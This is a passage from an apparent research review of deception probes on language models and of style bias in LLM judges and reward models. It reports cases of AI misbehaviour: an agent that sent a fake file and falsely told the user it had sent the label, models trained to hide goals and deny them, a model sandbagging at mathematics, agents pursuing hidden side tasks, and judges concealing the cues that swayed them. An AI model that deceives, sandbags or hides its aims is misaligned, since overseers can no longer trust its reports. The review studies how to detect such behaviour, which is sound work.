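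Some of Natarajan and colleagues' results count against the idea that a probe detects deceptive intent in general. The probe with the standard instructions flagged harmless fiction and a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, whose instructions favoured playing down a safety problem. The researchers suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. On the MASK questions about known facts, its AUROC was 0.374, so it usually gave honest replies higher deception scores than lies.

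Matching the instructions to the kind of deception helped. Across ten test sets, the average AUROC was 0.689 for the standard probe, 0.721 for the best single alternative and 0.797 when the researchers picked the best probe for each set after seeing the results. They conclude that companies should decide which kinds of deception worry them and build a probe for each. That is a sensible response to the failures, but the need for separate probes makes it less likely that any one probe has found what all deception has in common.

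A better test of intent uses lies that nobody requested. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, and compared its lies with instructed ones. The best probe trained on instructed lies had a balanced accuracy of 0.893 on spontaneous lies, compared with 0.934 for a probe trained on spontaneous ones. A probe trained on spontaneous lies reached 0.980 on instructed lies. The directions in activation space that separated lies from truth in the two settings were about 60 degrees apart, where 0 would mean the same direction and 90 no relation.

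Luikham also pushed the model's activations along these directions while it wrote. Pushing against the instructed direction turned about 97% of the spontaneous fabrications into honest replies, compared with 35% for random directions. So instructed and spontaneous lies seem to share something that affects what the model says, which recognition of an instruction's wording would not explain. The evidence comes from only one model and few fabrications. Each scenario also stated the true fact in the prompt, so a probe could have been detecting that the reply contradicted the prompt, whatever the model intended.

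### Agents and identical denials

A deception detector can score well without access to the agent's thoughts. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated apps and checked their reports against what they had done. One agent could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It created a text file with the same name, sent that instead, and told the user it had sent the printable label. The labels cover only whether a report misrepresents the record, not what the agent intended.

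To build their probes, the researchers replayed transcripts from Gemini models through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read its activations. The AUROC for false claims was 0.979. GLM had not taken the actions or written the reports, so the probe can't have detected an intention to deceive. It must have used something about the transcript that was reflected in GLM's activations, perhaps the contradiction between the report and the earlier tool results. That is useful for oversight, but it means a probe on internal activations can work as a text classifier.

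The probe was also less practical than its AUROC suggests. At a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught 18.9% of the 37 transcripts with false claims. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% all of them. Those false positive rates are per turn, and the runs averaged 16 turns, so an honest run has several chances to be wrongly flagged.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on far more varied data, 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. They tried to remove several shortcuts by making lies and honest replies equally common, controlling for length and number of messages, and mixing text from other sources into the sets that contained models' own replies. Nearly all the lies contradict something stated earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, so the labels are unusually accurate, with an estimated error rate of 0.74%. Some of the probes were more expressive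 than a linear probe and combined information from many layers and tokens.

To score a transcript, the researchers added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", ran the probe with the answer "Yes" and again with "No", and took the difference between the two scores. A feature of the transcript that raises both scores equally, such as a dramatic tone, cancels out.

On agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task, the best probes reached AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0% on two benchmarks, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the strongest models that monitored the agents' actions as text. The harmless examples included steps the same agents took before starting the side task, so recognising the hidden instruction was not enough to tell them apart from the harmful ones. But the text monitors did almost as well as the probes, so the transcripts contained plenty of evidence for a probe to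 use.

The identical denials from two models, mentioned earlier, are a stricter test. The probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 99.5%, which the wording can't explain. But the two models were trained differently, so the probe might have picked up some other difference between them. A second comparison rules this out by comparing each model's false denials of its own goal with the same model's honest denials of other goals. On five of eight models, the AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7%. Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had done much worse on them.

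In the comparison within a model, the probe might be responding to a familiar topic, because each model's training had covered its own goal. A further result makes this less likely. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers at a false positive rate of 2%, and flagged only 2% of the denials to free users. The model and the topic were the same in both cases. If the model has no such goal when it talks to free users, those denials were honest and the probe was right not to flag them.

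The AUROC was lowest, at 63%, for a model that deliberately did badly at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not have believed it had the hidden goal when asked. The AUROC rose to 93% once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour, which supports their argument. But this kind of explanation is risky, because it could excuse any missed lie. The researchers had also kept only lies that the model's reasoning revealed, although they removed the reasoning before running the probe. A model that never wrote down its goal might be harder to catch.

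The probes were not clearly better than asking the model. A simple score based on how likely the model was to admit rather than deny having lied had a median AUROC of 91.3% across the eight models, against 90.8% for the main probe. Both methods may use the same information about what the model believes. That would count against the explanation that the probes detect only surface features, but it would also mean that both methods could fail if a model learned to hide that information.

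These experiments show that the wording of the reply doesn't explain the results on one demanding test. Surface cues could still explain the results on the agent benchmarks, where most of the lies can be detected from the text, and why older probes flagged an actor's lines. The experiments also cover only statements that a model believes to be false. A model can deceive people with true statements, which a probe for false ones isn't designed to catch.

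## Do better instructions, reasoning or panels make judges ignore style?

The easiest fixes don't require retraining the judge. A developer can change the grading instructions, have the judge reason before it answers, take a vote among several judges, or rewrite every reply in a neutral style before the judge grades it. One of the largest reported improvements came from replacing a rubric with a shorter one.

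### Instructions

Adding a refusal reversed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts when Zhou and colleagues gave it a long rubric, but only 1.7% when they gave it a short one. Both rubrics warned against judging tone, so this warning doesn't explain the difference. The long one also included an instruction to mark a reply unsafe if it begins by refusing and then supplies the harmful detail.

Something else must have made the difference. The long rubric listed things that don't count as harmful, including refusing, moralising and adding disclaimers. A harmful reply that opens with a refusal partly matches that list, and a weak judge may call it harmless for that reason. With the short rubric, which had no such list, the judge only had to decide whether specific, convincing and usable harmful content was present. Zhou and colleagues changed the list, the length and the exact wording all at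 once, so any of them could have been responsible.

They don't seem to have made the judge generally more likely to call responses unsafe, because the published counts imply that GPT-4o-mini passed about 260 of the 300 refusals under either rubric. Such a shift would have lowered this flip rate without improving the judge's judgment.

The long rubric didn't fail with every model. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen-Plus used it, the added refusal reversed less than 1% of their correct verdicts. The failures came from the combination of prompt and model, so a developer who changes the model has to test the prompt again.

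More detailed rubrics can also help. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave small Qwen3 models a checklist that spelled out what a proper refusal contains. Accuracy at choosing the safer of two replies rose from 84% to 95% for the 4-billion-parameter model, but fell from 48% to 44% for the 0.6-billion-parameter one. The test used ordinary pairs of replies, so these figures don't measure whether the checklist helped the models ignore style.

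Another approach is to warn the judge about particular biases. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, tried this with five judges after adding a false statement that most people preferred the worse answer. The experiment shows what such warnings can do, although it tested a claim about popularity rather than style. The table gives the judges' average accuracy on one set of preference pairs and on chemistry questions with ten options.

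| Condition | Preference pairs | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| No false statement | 64% | 50% |
| False statement | 47% | 50% |
| With a warning about specific biases | 66% | 48% |
| With a general request to check for bias | 57% | 58% |
| With five worked examples | 74% | 54% |

The specific warning restored the lost accuracy on the preference pairs. The worked examples raised accuracy to 10 points above where it had started, so they must have done more than remove the bias. The majority is wrong in the example that Wang and colleagues print, as it was in every test item. A judge could have learned to pick the answer the majority supposedly rejected, which was always right in the test items with two answers. This shortcut would fail whenever the majority was right.

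### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that reasons first can check the content before giving a verdict. Jayarao and colleagues tested this on one model, Qwen3-4B, by switching its reasoning mode on and off. When a language model had padded the wrong reply in each pair, the judge's consistency was 73.9% without reasoning and 83.5% with it. On the harder chat comparisons, consistency rose from 59% to 72%, so many verdicts still changed. Some of the gain may not be specific to padding, since reasoning also made the judge more consistent when the researchers added an irrelevant sentence.

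Reasoning helped much more with some subjects than others. It raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to 96% on mathematics and code, but only from 84% to 88% on safety, where the two smaller models gained almost nothing. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they attached a fake authority to a wrong answer. The table shows how far accuracy fell for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first, and its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1.

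| Subject | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27 points | 3 points |
| Chemistry | 31 points | 13 points |
| History | 18 points | 17 points |
| Psychology | 12 points | 12 points |

R1 resisted the false authority where it could work out the answer, but had no real advantage where it mostly had to recall the answer. But in a second comparison, a reasoning version of Llama 3.3 lost more accuracy than the ordinary version in every subject except chemistry.

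R1 tended to favour the later of two answers, but reasoning doesn't seem to be the main cause of this bias. Wang and colleagues suspected that R1 treated the earlier answer as a draft. They inserted a short phrase between the answers that imitated a pause for thought, and this pushed the DeepSeek judges towards the second answer, an effect they call "superficial reflection bias". But V3, which doesn't reason first, preferred later answers even more strongly than R1. On one dataset, V3 was right 39% of the time when the better answer came first and 93% when it came second, compared with 60% and 85% for R1. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* tested a similar phrase, which reversed 11% of R1's correct verdicts and 34% of those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that also doesn't reason first.

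There is direct evidence that reasoning doesn't always make safety filters more accurate. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same small Llama model twice on about 127,000 labelled examples. One version learned to write its reasoning before its verdict, and the other to give only the verdict. The reasoning version had an average F1 score of 81.35, and the verdict-only version 81.42. LeanGuard, Na's own guard, doesn't reason and has about a third as many parameters, and it scored 82.90.

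Na also tested whether the reasoning affected the verdict. Generating the reasoning several times and taking the majority verdict changed the outcome for only about 5% of inputs. A probe on the model's activations was as confident that an input was harmful near the start of the reasoning as at the end, which suggests that the verdict was usually fixed before the model wrote anything. The guards were small models trained to imitate written reasoning, and Na measured their accuracy, not their sensitivity to style. A stronger model may benefit more from reasoning, and the benchmarks may be too easy to require it.

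Written reasoning is also an unreliable way to catch a bias. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that judges responded to superficial cues, such as labels about dates or education, but often didn't mention them in their explanations. They acknowledged the cues less often for creative writing than for factual answers. A supervisor reading such an explanation could easily conclude that only the content affected the verdict.

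The best 2026 evidence for reasoning judges comes from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, which mostly added an attractive feature to the worse of two replies or removed one from the better. Across 12 kinds of bias, these changes reversed 10–12% of the correct verdicts of three reasoning models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini), compared with 22–42% for most of the other judges that gave written verdicts. The exception was Kimi-K2-Instruct, a large model that doesn't reason first, at 12.4%. General ability could therefore explain much of the reasoning models' advantage. In Zhou and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen-Plus resisted the added refusal even though a 16-token limit on the whole answer left them no room to reason.

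### Panels

Voting helps if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose that a restyled reply misleads each of three judges 10% of the time, and the majority decides:

| How the errors overlap | How often the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| The errors are independent | 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% |
| 5% of replies mislead all three, and the other errors are independent | 5.8% |
| The same 10% of replies mislead all three | 10% |

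If all three judges make the same errors, a panel is no better than one judge and costs three times as much. A panel can also be worse than its best member. If the judges' errors were independent, the added refusal would mislead a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Llama Guard 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 alone. The panel is safer only for someone who doesn't know which judge is weak.

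Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built three juries for comparing the safety of replies. One contained the larger model from each family, and another contained the smaller models. The third combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, chosen partly because their verdicts matched people's well or changed little with restyling, and partly because Claude and Llama had opposite biases towards the first or second reply. Restyling affected this jury less than the other two, and much less than it generally affected individual judges. Apologies and the order of the replies still influenced its verdicts.

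The jurors' individual results suggest why the apology remained a problem. When two replies were identical except for an apology, Llama favoured the apologetic one by 66% and Claude by 46%, while Command R Plus nearly always called a tie. Two of the three votes therefore tended to go the same way. Voting can cancel opposing preferences, such as for the first and second positions, but not one that most jurors share. The researchers also chose this jury after seeing how its members had done on the same data, so it might do worse on new replies.

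A common way to describe the overlap is to ask how many independent judges a panel is worth. If K judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the answer is

effective number of judges = K / (1 + (K − 1) · ρ)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.206 among ten open-weight judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth fewer than five (1/0.206). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a nine-judge panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and that no way of weighting the votes could raise that to three.

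Asking the same judge repeatedly helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from the same Qwen3 judge. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest judge's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, the flip rate for the added refusal fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%.

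Mixing models from different companies is the usual remedy, but only a partial one. Yang and colleagues' mixed juries did worse than they would have if their models' errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not eliminate shared errors. Frequent disagreement among judges doesn't show that a panel is useful, either. On financial advice, one judge that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested applied a stricter standard than the rest. A vote would have overruled that judge without settling which standard the policy required.

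### Rewriting the reply first

If style misleads a judge, removing the style should remove the error. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RealMath-Eval* on 224 answers from real high-school mathematics exams. The judges had a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem. One judge, Gemini 3 Pro, differed from the expert's mark by at least two points on 28.7% of the students' answers, but on only 12.8% of answers that language models had written to the same problems. A second human marker, who checked 50 of the students' answers, never differed from the expert by two points or more.

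Students write less tidily than language models, so style was a plausible cause of the judge's errors. The researchers took 72 answers that the judge had mismarked by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format, keeping the mathematical argument. The judge was still off by at least two points on 64 of them (88.9%) and gave exactly the right mark to only two.

This is evidence against style as the main cause. If untidy presentation had caused the errors, fixing it should have removed most of them. Some of the eight improvements may even be due to chance, because the researchers had chosen answers the judge had marked badly, and marking the same answers again would probably have corrected a few.

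The judge seems to have had trouble with the reasoning itself. Mao and colleagues analysed 64 answers that the judge had marked badly. Of the errors, 41% concerned how severely to penalise a mistake, often because the judge gave credit for logic that wasn't there. In another 31%, the judge was too lenient about gaps in the argument. The remaining 28% involved skipped steps or unusual formatting, so presentation may have played a part.

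Other remedies did no better on these answers. Asking Gemini 3 Pro to verify its marking raised the share of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%, and a vote among several agents raised it to 31.2%. Even when shown two marked answers to the same problem, the judge matched the expert's mark less than 40% of the time.

Neutral rewriting might still work against a true style error. Deleting the refusal from the start of a harmful reply, for example, would presumably have helped GPT-4o-mini. But rewriting can also damage the evidence. GPT-4o corrected typing errors no matter what Reber and colleagues asked it to change, and a rewriter that corrected a faulty step in a proof would hide the error the judge was supposed to find. Removing hedges would do similar harm if the judge were assessing honesty.

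### Stronger judges

More capable judges are usually harder to mislead. Yang and colleagues tested eight judges and found that those with higher accuracy on a set of deliberately misleading pairs tended to change their verdicts less often when the two replies were swapped (a correlation of −0.96). Their measure of bias towards harmlessly padded text fell from 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model to about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Large models also did well when prompted to detect lies.

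Even capable judges are swayed by style. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, o4-mini was among the most accurate judges on unaltered pairs, yet added length reversed 30.5% of its correct verdicts. Attractive formatting reversed 22.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts. These figures include some ordinary inconsistency, because verdicts also changed in the other direction: across all the tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the larger model in a family was usually less swayed by apologies than the smaller one, but GPT-4 Turbo was the most easily swayed of all 11 judges.

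A judge that has agreed with people may also stop agreeing with them as the models it grades improve. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used an LLM-based evaluator that had agreed strongly with people on earlier stories. On 60 new pairs, the evaluator preferred the reasoning model's story in 59, while human readers preferred the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time. Stories with shorter sentences tended to get higher scores, which suggests that style affected the evaluator's choices. But sentence length can't be the whole explanation, because the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of nearly the same length and the evaluator still chose the reasoning model's story in 19 of 20 pairs.

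There has been little testing of whether style changes the safety verdicts of the strongest current judges. Mao and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, but on marking exams. Zhou and colleagues left out the leading models because of cost and usage limits. Their whole experiment cost less than $10 in model fees, though, so a developer could afford to repeat it on a stronger judge before relying on it.

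## Can style bias be trained or edited out of reward models?

Developers can try to reduce a reward model's style bias by changing the training data, adding to the training objective, or editing the network after training. They can't do it by rewriting a rubric, because a reward model takes no grading instructions. Methods of all three kinds from 2025 and 2026 reduced biases they were designed to reduce. It is harder to do this without making the reward model worse at scoring responses.

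### What removal should do to accuracy

Three of the studies below used RM-Bench, where style favours the right answer on the Easy split, the wrong answer on Hard and neither on Normal. A simple model predicts the accuracy on each split. Suppose the right answer scores 0.5 higher than the wrong one on average because of its content, the more attractive style adds a bonus s, and everything else adds normally distributed variation to the difference in scores, with a standard deviation of 1. Accuracy is then Φ(0.5 + s) on Easy, Φ(0.5) on Normal and Φ(0.5 − s) on Hard, where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x.

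| Style bonus s | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90% | 69% | 38% | 66% |
| 0.4 | 82% | 69% | 54% | 68% |
| 0 | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| −0.4 | 54% | 69% | 82% | 68% |

Removing the style bonus lowers Easy accuracy because some of the correct answers had outscored the wrong ones only on style. This drop alone doesn't indicate damage, but a drop in Normal accuracy would. A Hard score above the Easy score would mean the repair had gone too far and biased the model towards plain answers.

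### Changing the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues made new training pairs to counter bias towards the five features they had studied. To reduce a preference for jargon, for example, they took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither reply contained jargon and had GPT-4o add some to the losing reply. They kept the original winner, so a reward model that favoured jargon would tend to choose the wrong reply. They then fine-tuned the reward models on the new pairs, mixed with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

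The reward models' average rate of disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on the general benchmark RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original models had preferred lists about as often as people did and flattery less often, so they had no excess preference for either to remove.

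The method can overshoot because the added feature is always in the losing reply, so the model learns that jargon is bad rather than irrelevant. Suppose the original data contain 1,000 pairs in which only one reply has jargon, and that reply wins 544 of them. A reward model that used only this feature would learn a bonus for jargon of log(544/456), or 0.18. Adding 88 counterexamples would bring the bonus to zero, and adding 500 would turn it into a penalty of 0.56. The right number of counterexamples differs by feature, and it is zero for a feature whose reward already matches people's preference.

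Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use altered replies only to test the reward model during training. They take the winning reply in each pair and make plainer versions with fixed rules, for example by stripping Markdown or deleting repeated sentences. They then measure how much the current reward model's margin over the losing reply changes:

sensitivity = average change in margin + extra penalty × share of plain versions that lose

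weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

If stripping the Markdown cuts a reply's margin from 1.2 to 0.5, the sensitivity is 0.7 and the original pair gets 0.3 of its usual weight in training. If the margin falls only to 1.1, the pair gets 0.9 of its usual weight. The reward model learns less from pairs whose outcome depends on presentation, but no training pair labels plain text as better. Liu and colleagues also tried using the plain versions as extra training pairs, and overall RM-Bench accuracy was slightly lower (71.8–72.6%, against 73.1%).

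A plain version that had lost some content would make a good pair look suspect, so they filter the versions:

- A version must differ from the original and share at least 55% of its tokens. The minimum is 75% for code and 85% for mathematics.
- In mathematics and code, every number must survive.
- The rules shorten a reply only if it is much longer than the losing one.
- If no version passes, the pair keeps its full weight.

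These checks are easy to run but crude. Deleting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving nearly all its tokens in place. Fixed rules are less likely to make such a change than a language model rewriting freely.

With a reward model built on Qwen3-4B, Hard accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, Normal rose from 74.4% to 78.2%, and Easy barely changed (91.3% to 91.1%). On Qwen3-8B, Hard accuracy rose by 4.6 points with no loss on Easy. The rise on Normal shows that the models also became better at recognising errors, so reduced reliance on style explains only part of the Hard gain. The smaller model still scored 41 points higher on Easy than on Hard, down from 50. When Liu and colleagues computed the weights only once, before training, the results were worse than with no weights, because the model had not yet developed the biases the weights were meant to detect.

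*Patterning in Practice* (September 2026) describes a method that adds no text and instead works out how much each existing pair contributes to the bias. The researchers used 74,508 Skywork pairs and a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B:

1. They train the reward model as usual.
2. They sample many slightly different copies by continuing to train with random noise, while keeping the copies close to the original.
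3. For each copy, they record the loss (how badly it predicts the labels) on every training pair and on each RM-Bench split.
4. They estimate each pair's influence on a split as −Cov(loss on the split, loss on the pair − average training loss). If copies that do badly on a pair also tend to do badly on Hard, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard.
5. They choose a target (a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard) and solve for the smallest change in the weights that should produce it.
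6. They retrain with the new weights. When a weight comes out negative, as it did for 5.3% of pairs, they swap the winner and the loser.

Averaged over five training runs, the results were:

| RM-Bench items | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
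| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Safety items that deserve an answer | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |

Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.4. Chat improved the most and code hardly changed. On chat, the Easy and Hard scores became equal, so the model no longer favoured either style on average. Both were still about 8 points below Normal, which suggests that style differences still interfered with individual comparisons.

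The last row of the table shows a serious side effect. On Easy, accuracy fell to near chance on items that test whether a reward model prefers a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal. The researchers could look for the cause because each weight belongs to a particular training pair. They found 2,112 pairs in which the losing reply was a refusal and the winner was more than twice as long. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and reversed the label on 27% of them, so in those cases it was training the model to prefer the refusal. When the researchers reset the 2,112 weights to 1 and retrained, the accuracy drop on these Easy items shrank from 44 points to 13, and the overall gain on Hard rose slightly to 14.6 points.

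A finer target with separate losses for each subject nearly eliminated the drop on the safety items, but the gain on Hard was smaller (10.2 points) and accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points instead of 1.4.

The main weakness is that the researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, but they consulted it when choosing their settings. Reusing the weights to train other models gives some evidence that the weights capture something about the data. Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points on a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 on a larger one, but only 2.8 on a Llama model. Computing the influences took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

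### Changing the training objective

Another approach leaves the data unchanged and penalises reliance on style during training. ODIN, with its separate scores for quality and length, was an early example from 2024. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that ODIN measures dependence on length by linear correlation, which can miss a nonlinear relationship. If replies of 100, 200 and 300 words always get rewards of 0, 1 and 0, the correlation between length and reward is zero, even though length completely determines the reward.

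Their method, FiMi-RM, learns the curve first. It begins with ordinary training, which produces a reward model with the usual length bias. A second, much smaller network then receives only the length of each reply and learns to produce a number r̂ that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward r. In the last stage, the reward model trains on

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + |correlation between r and r̂|

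The first term preserves the reward model's ability to predict preferences, and the second penalises any part of the reward that length alone could predict. The curve changes as the reward model does, so training alternates between the two networks every eight steps. Zhao and colleagues found that reward rose almost linearly with length for short replies, then levelled off, and sometimes fell slightly for very long ones. A fixed penalty per word would therefore be too small for short replies or too large for long ones.

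FiMi-RM became less accurate on pairs where people had chosen the longer reply and more accurate on pairs where they had chosen the shorter one. Its overall accuracy fell slightly. Zhao and colleagues argue that this drop isn't a loss of ability, because people chose the longer reply in 58% of the test pairs, so a model that only compared lengths would get 58% right. Their argument is fair, but the penalty suppresses any reward for useful detail as well as the reward for padding.

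A penalty of this kind requires a named feature. CausalRM, the method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, doesn't. It converts the network's activations for a prompt and reply into two lists of numbers, one "causal" and one "non-causal", and computes the reward from the causal list alone. Training adds three constraints to the usual preference loss:

- A bottleneck penalises the causal list for carrying more information than it needs to predict preferences.
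- A decoder tries to reconstruct the original activations from both lists together, so information left out of the causal list has to go into the other one.
- An extra network tries to predict preferences from the non-causal list, while the rest of the system trains to make it fail.

To test the method, the researchers planted a shortcut by adding a stock phrase of eager compliance to the start of 80% of the winning replies and 20% of the losing ones in the training data. If the phrase was added to each reply independently, the reply with the phrase won in 94% of the pairs where only one had it. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in winning and losing replies. Compared with training and testing on unaltered data, accuracy was 11.4 points lower for an ordinary reward model and 1.7 points lower for CausalRM.

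That is an impressive result, and the method's design doesn't fully explain it. The training objective identifies what predicts people's choices, not what caused them. Under this objective, a phrase that predicts the winner 94% of the time belongs in the causal list, and the third constraint pushes it out of the non-causal list. The bottleneck may have made the model rely on broader evidence of quality, but preference data can't justify the name "causal". The gains on unaltered data were smaller. In dialogue, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 72.3% on the dataset used for training and from 59.7% to 62.3% on others.

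### Editing the trained network

A developer who has only the finished reward model can edit its activations. Fein and colleagues do this by null-space projection. They collect activations for replies with a style feature and for matching replies without it, take the average of each group, and subtract one from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference gives a direction p that represents the feature. Before the reward model computes its score from an activation h, they remove the part of h that lies along p:

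h′ = h − (p · h) p

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Let the padding direction be p = (0.6, 0.8), and let the reward be the first coordinate minus twice the second.

| Answer | Activation | Reward | p · h | Edited activation | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, concise | (2, 1) | 0 | 2.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 2.0 |
| Right, padded | (3.2, 2.6) | −2 | 4.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 2.0 |
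| Wrong | (1, 1) | −1 | 1.4 | (0.16, −0.12) | 0.4 |

Padding had moved the right answer two units along p, which lowered its score below the wrong answer's. After the edit, the padded and unpadded versions of the right answer have the same score, which is higher than the wrong answer's. The edit works here because the right and wrong answers differ partly outside p. If they had differed only along p, the edit would have given them the same score.

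The edit greatly reduced the effects of length and hedging in most of the five reward models. The table shows how padding or hedging the right answer changed each model's accuracy, in percentage points, before and after the edit. A model with no length bias would have zero in the padding column.

| Reward model | Effect of padding | Effect of hedging |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | +34.2 → +0.8 | −9.4 → +3.6 |
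| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | −30.6 → +1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | −23.1 → −1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | −22.6 → −0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | −27.1 → −0.8 |

The same edit corrected a preference for long answers in the oldest model and a penalty for them in the others. It had little effect elsewhere, with average accuracy on RewardBench 2 falling from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length edit and not changing after the hedging edit. But the oldest model's accuracy on padded answers fell from 84% to 47%, because its earlier accuracy on them had depended entirely on length.

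With the hedging direction removed, the reward models favored or penalized hedges partly according to what they could work out themselves. This was better than indifference to hedges, which should help wrong answers and slightly hurt right ones. On MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice questions, Skywork-Llama 8B had preferred the direct version of the right answer to the hedged one about 99% of the time. After the edit, that fell to 65% on questions it could answer and 34% on questions it got wrong.

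Removing too much can destroy this kind of information. When answers carried labels of low, medium or high confidence, a full-strength edit to Skywork-Llama 8B cut the correlation between the label the model preferred and whether the answer was correct, from 0.35 to 0.13. A half-strength edit left the correlation unchanged. For Skywork-Qwen 8B, however, the full-strength edit raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39.

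Position bias was only partly removed. On multiple-choice math questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four answer positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for the OpenAssistant model but stayed at about 7.6 points for Skywork-Llama 8B.

Editing did not reliably fix sycophancy. After Fein and colleagues removed a direction for agreeing with the user, Skywork-Qwen 8B accepted a user's wrong suggestion 16% of the time on a set of reasoning tasks, down from 37%. But it also accepted correct suggestions less often on questions it would otherwise have got wrong (17%, down from 57%). On school mathematics, AllenAI's model accepted more wrong suggestions after the edit than before. A user's suggestion is evidence about the answer, and the reward models seem to represent deferring to the user and using that evidence along the same direction. Fein and colleagues argue that a preference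 for familiar writing styles would also be hard to remove this way, because it is mixed up with content and has different sources in different prompts.

### The trade-off between Easy and Hard

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (April 2026) presents CIRM, an edit that targets individual neurons and is meant to avoid losing accuracy where style and quality agree. The researchers measured five style features: length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. Using 500 benchmark items, they found the neurons whose activations rose or fell most consistently with each feature. When the reward model scores a new reply, CIRM sets those neurons' activations to their median values, so they contribute the same amount whatever the style.

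CIRM was compared with two corrections for length. One subtracts a fixed amount from the reward per character. The other, local regression, estimates how reward changes with length among replies of similar length and subtracts that effect. The two reward models, GRM and FsfairX, have about 2 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | Easy minus Hard |
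|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% | 41.0 |
| GRM, length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 68.9% | 32.8 |
| GRM, local regression | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% | 2.6 |
| GRM, CIRM | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 38.6 |
| FsfairX, none | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% | 38.6 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% | 22.8 |
| FsfairX, local regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% | −20.4 |
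| FsfairX, CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% | 39.9 |

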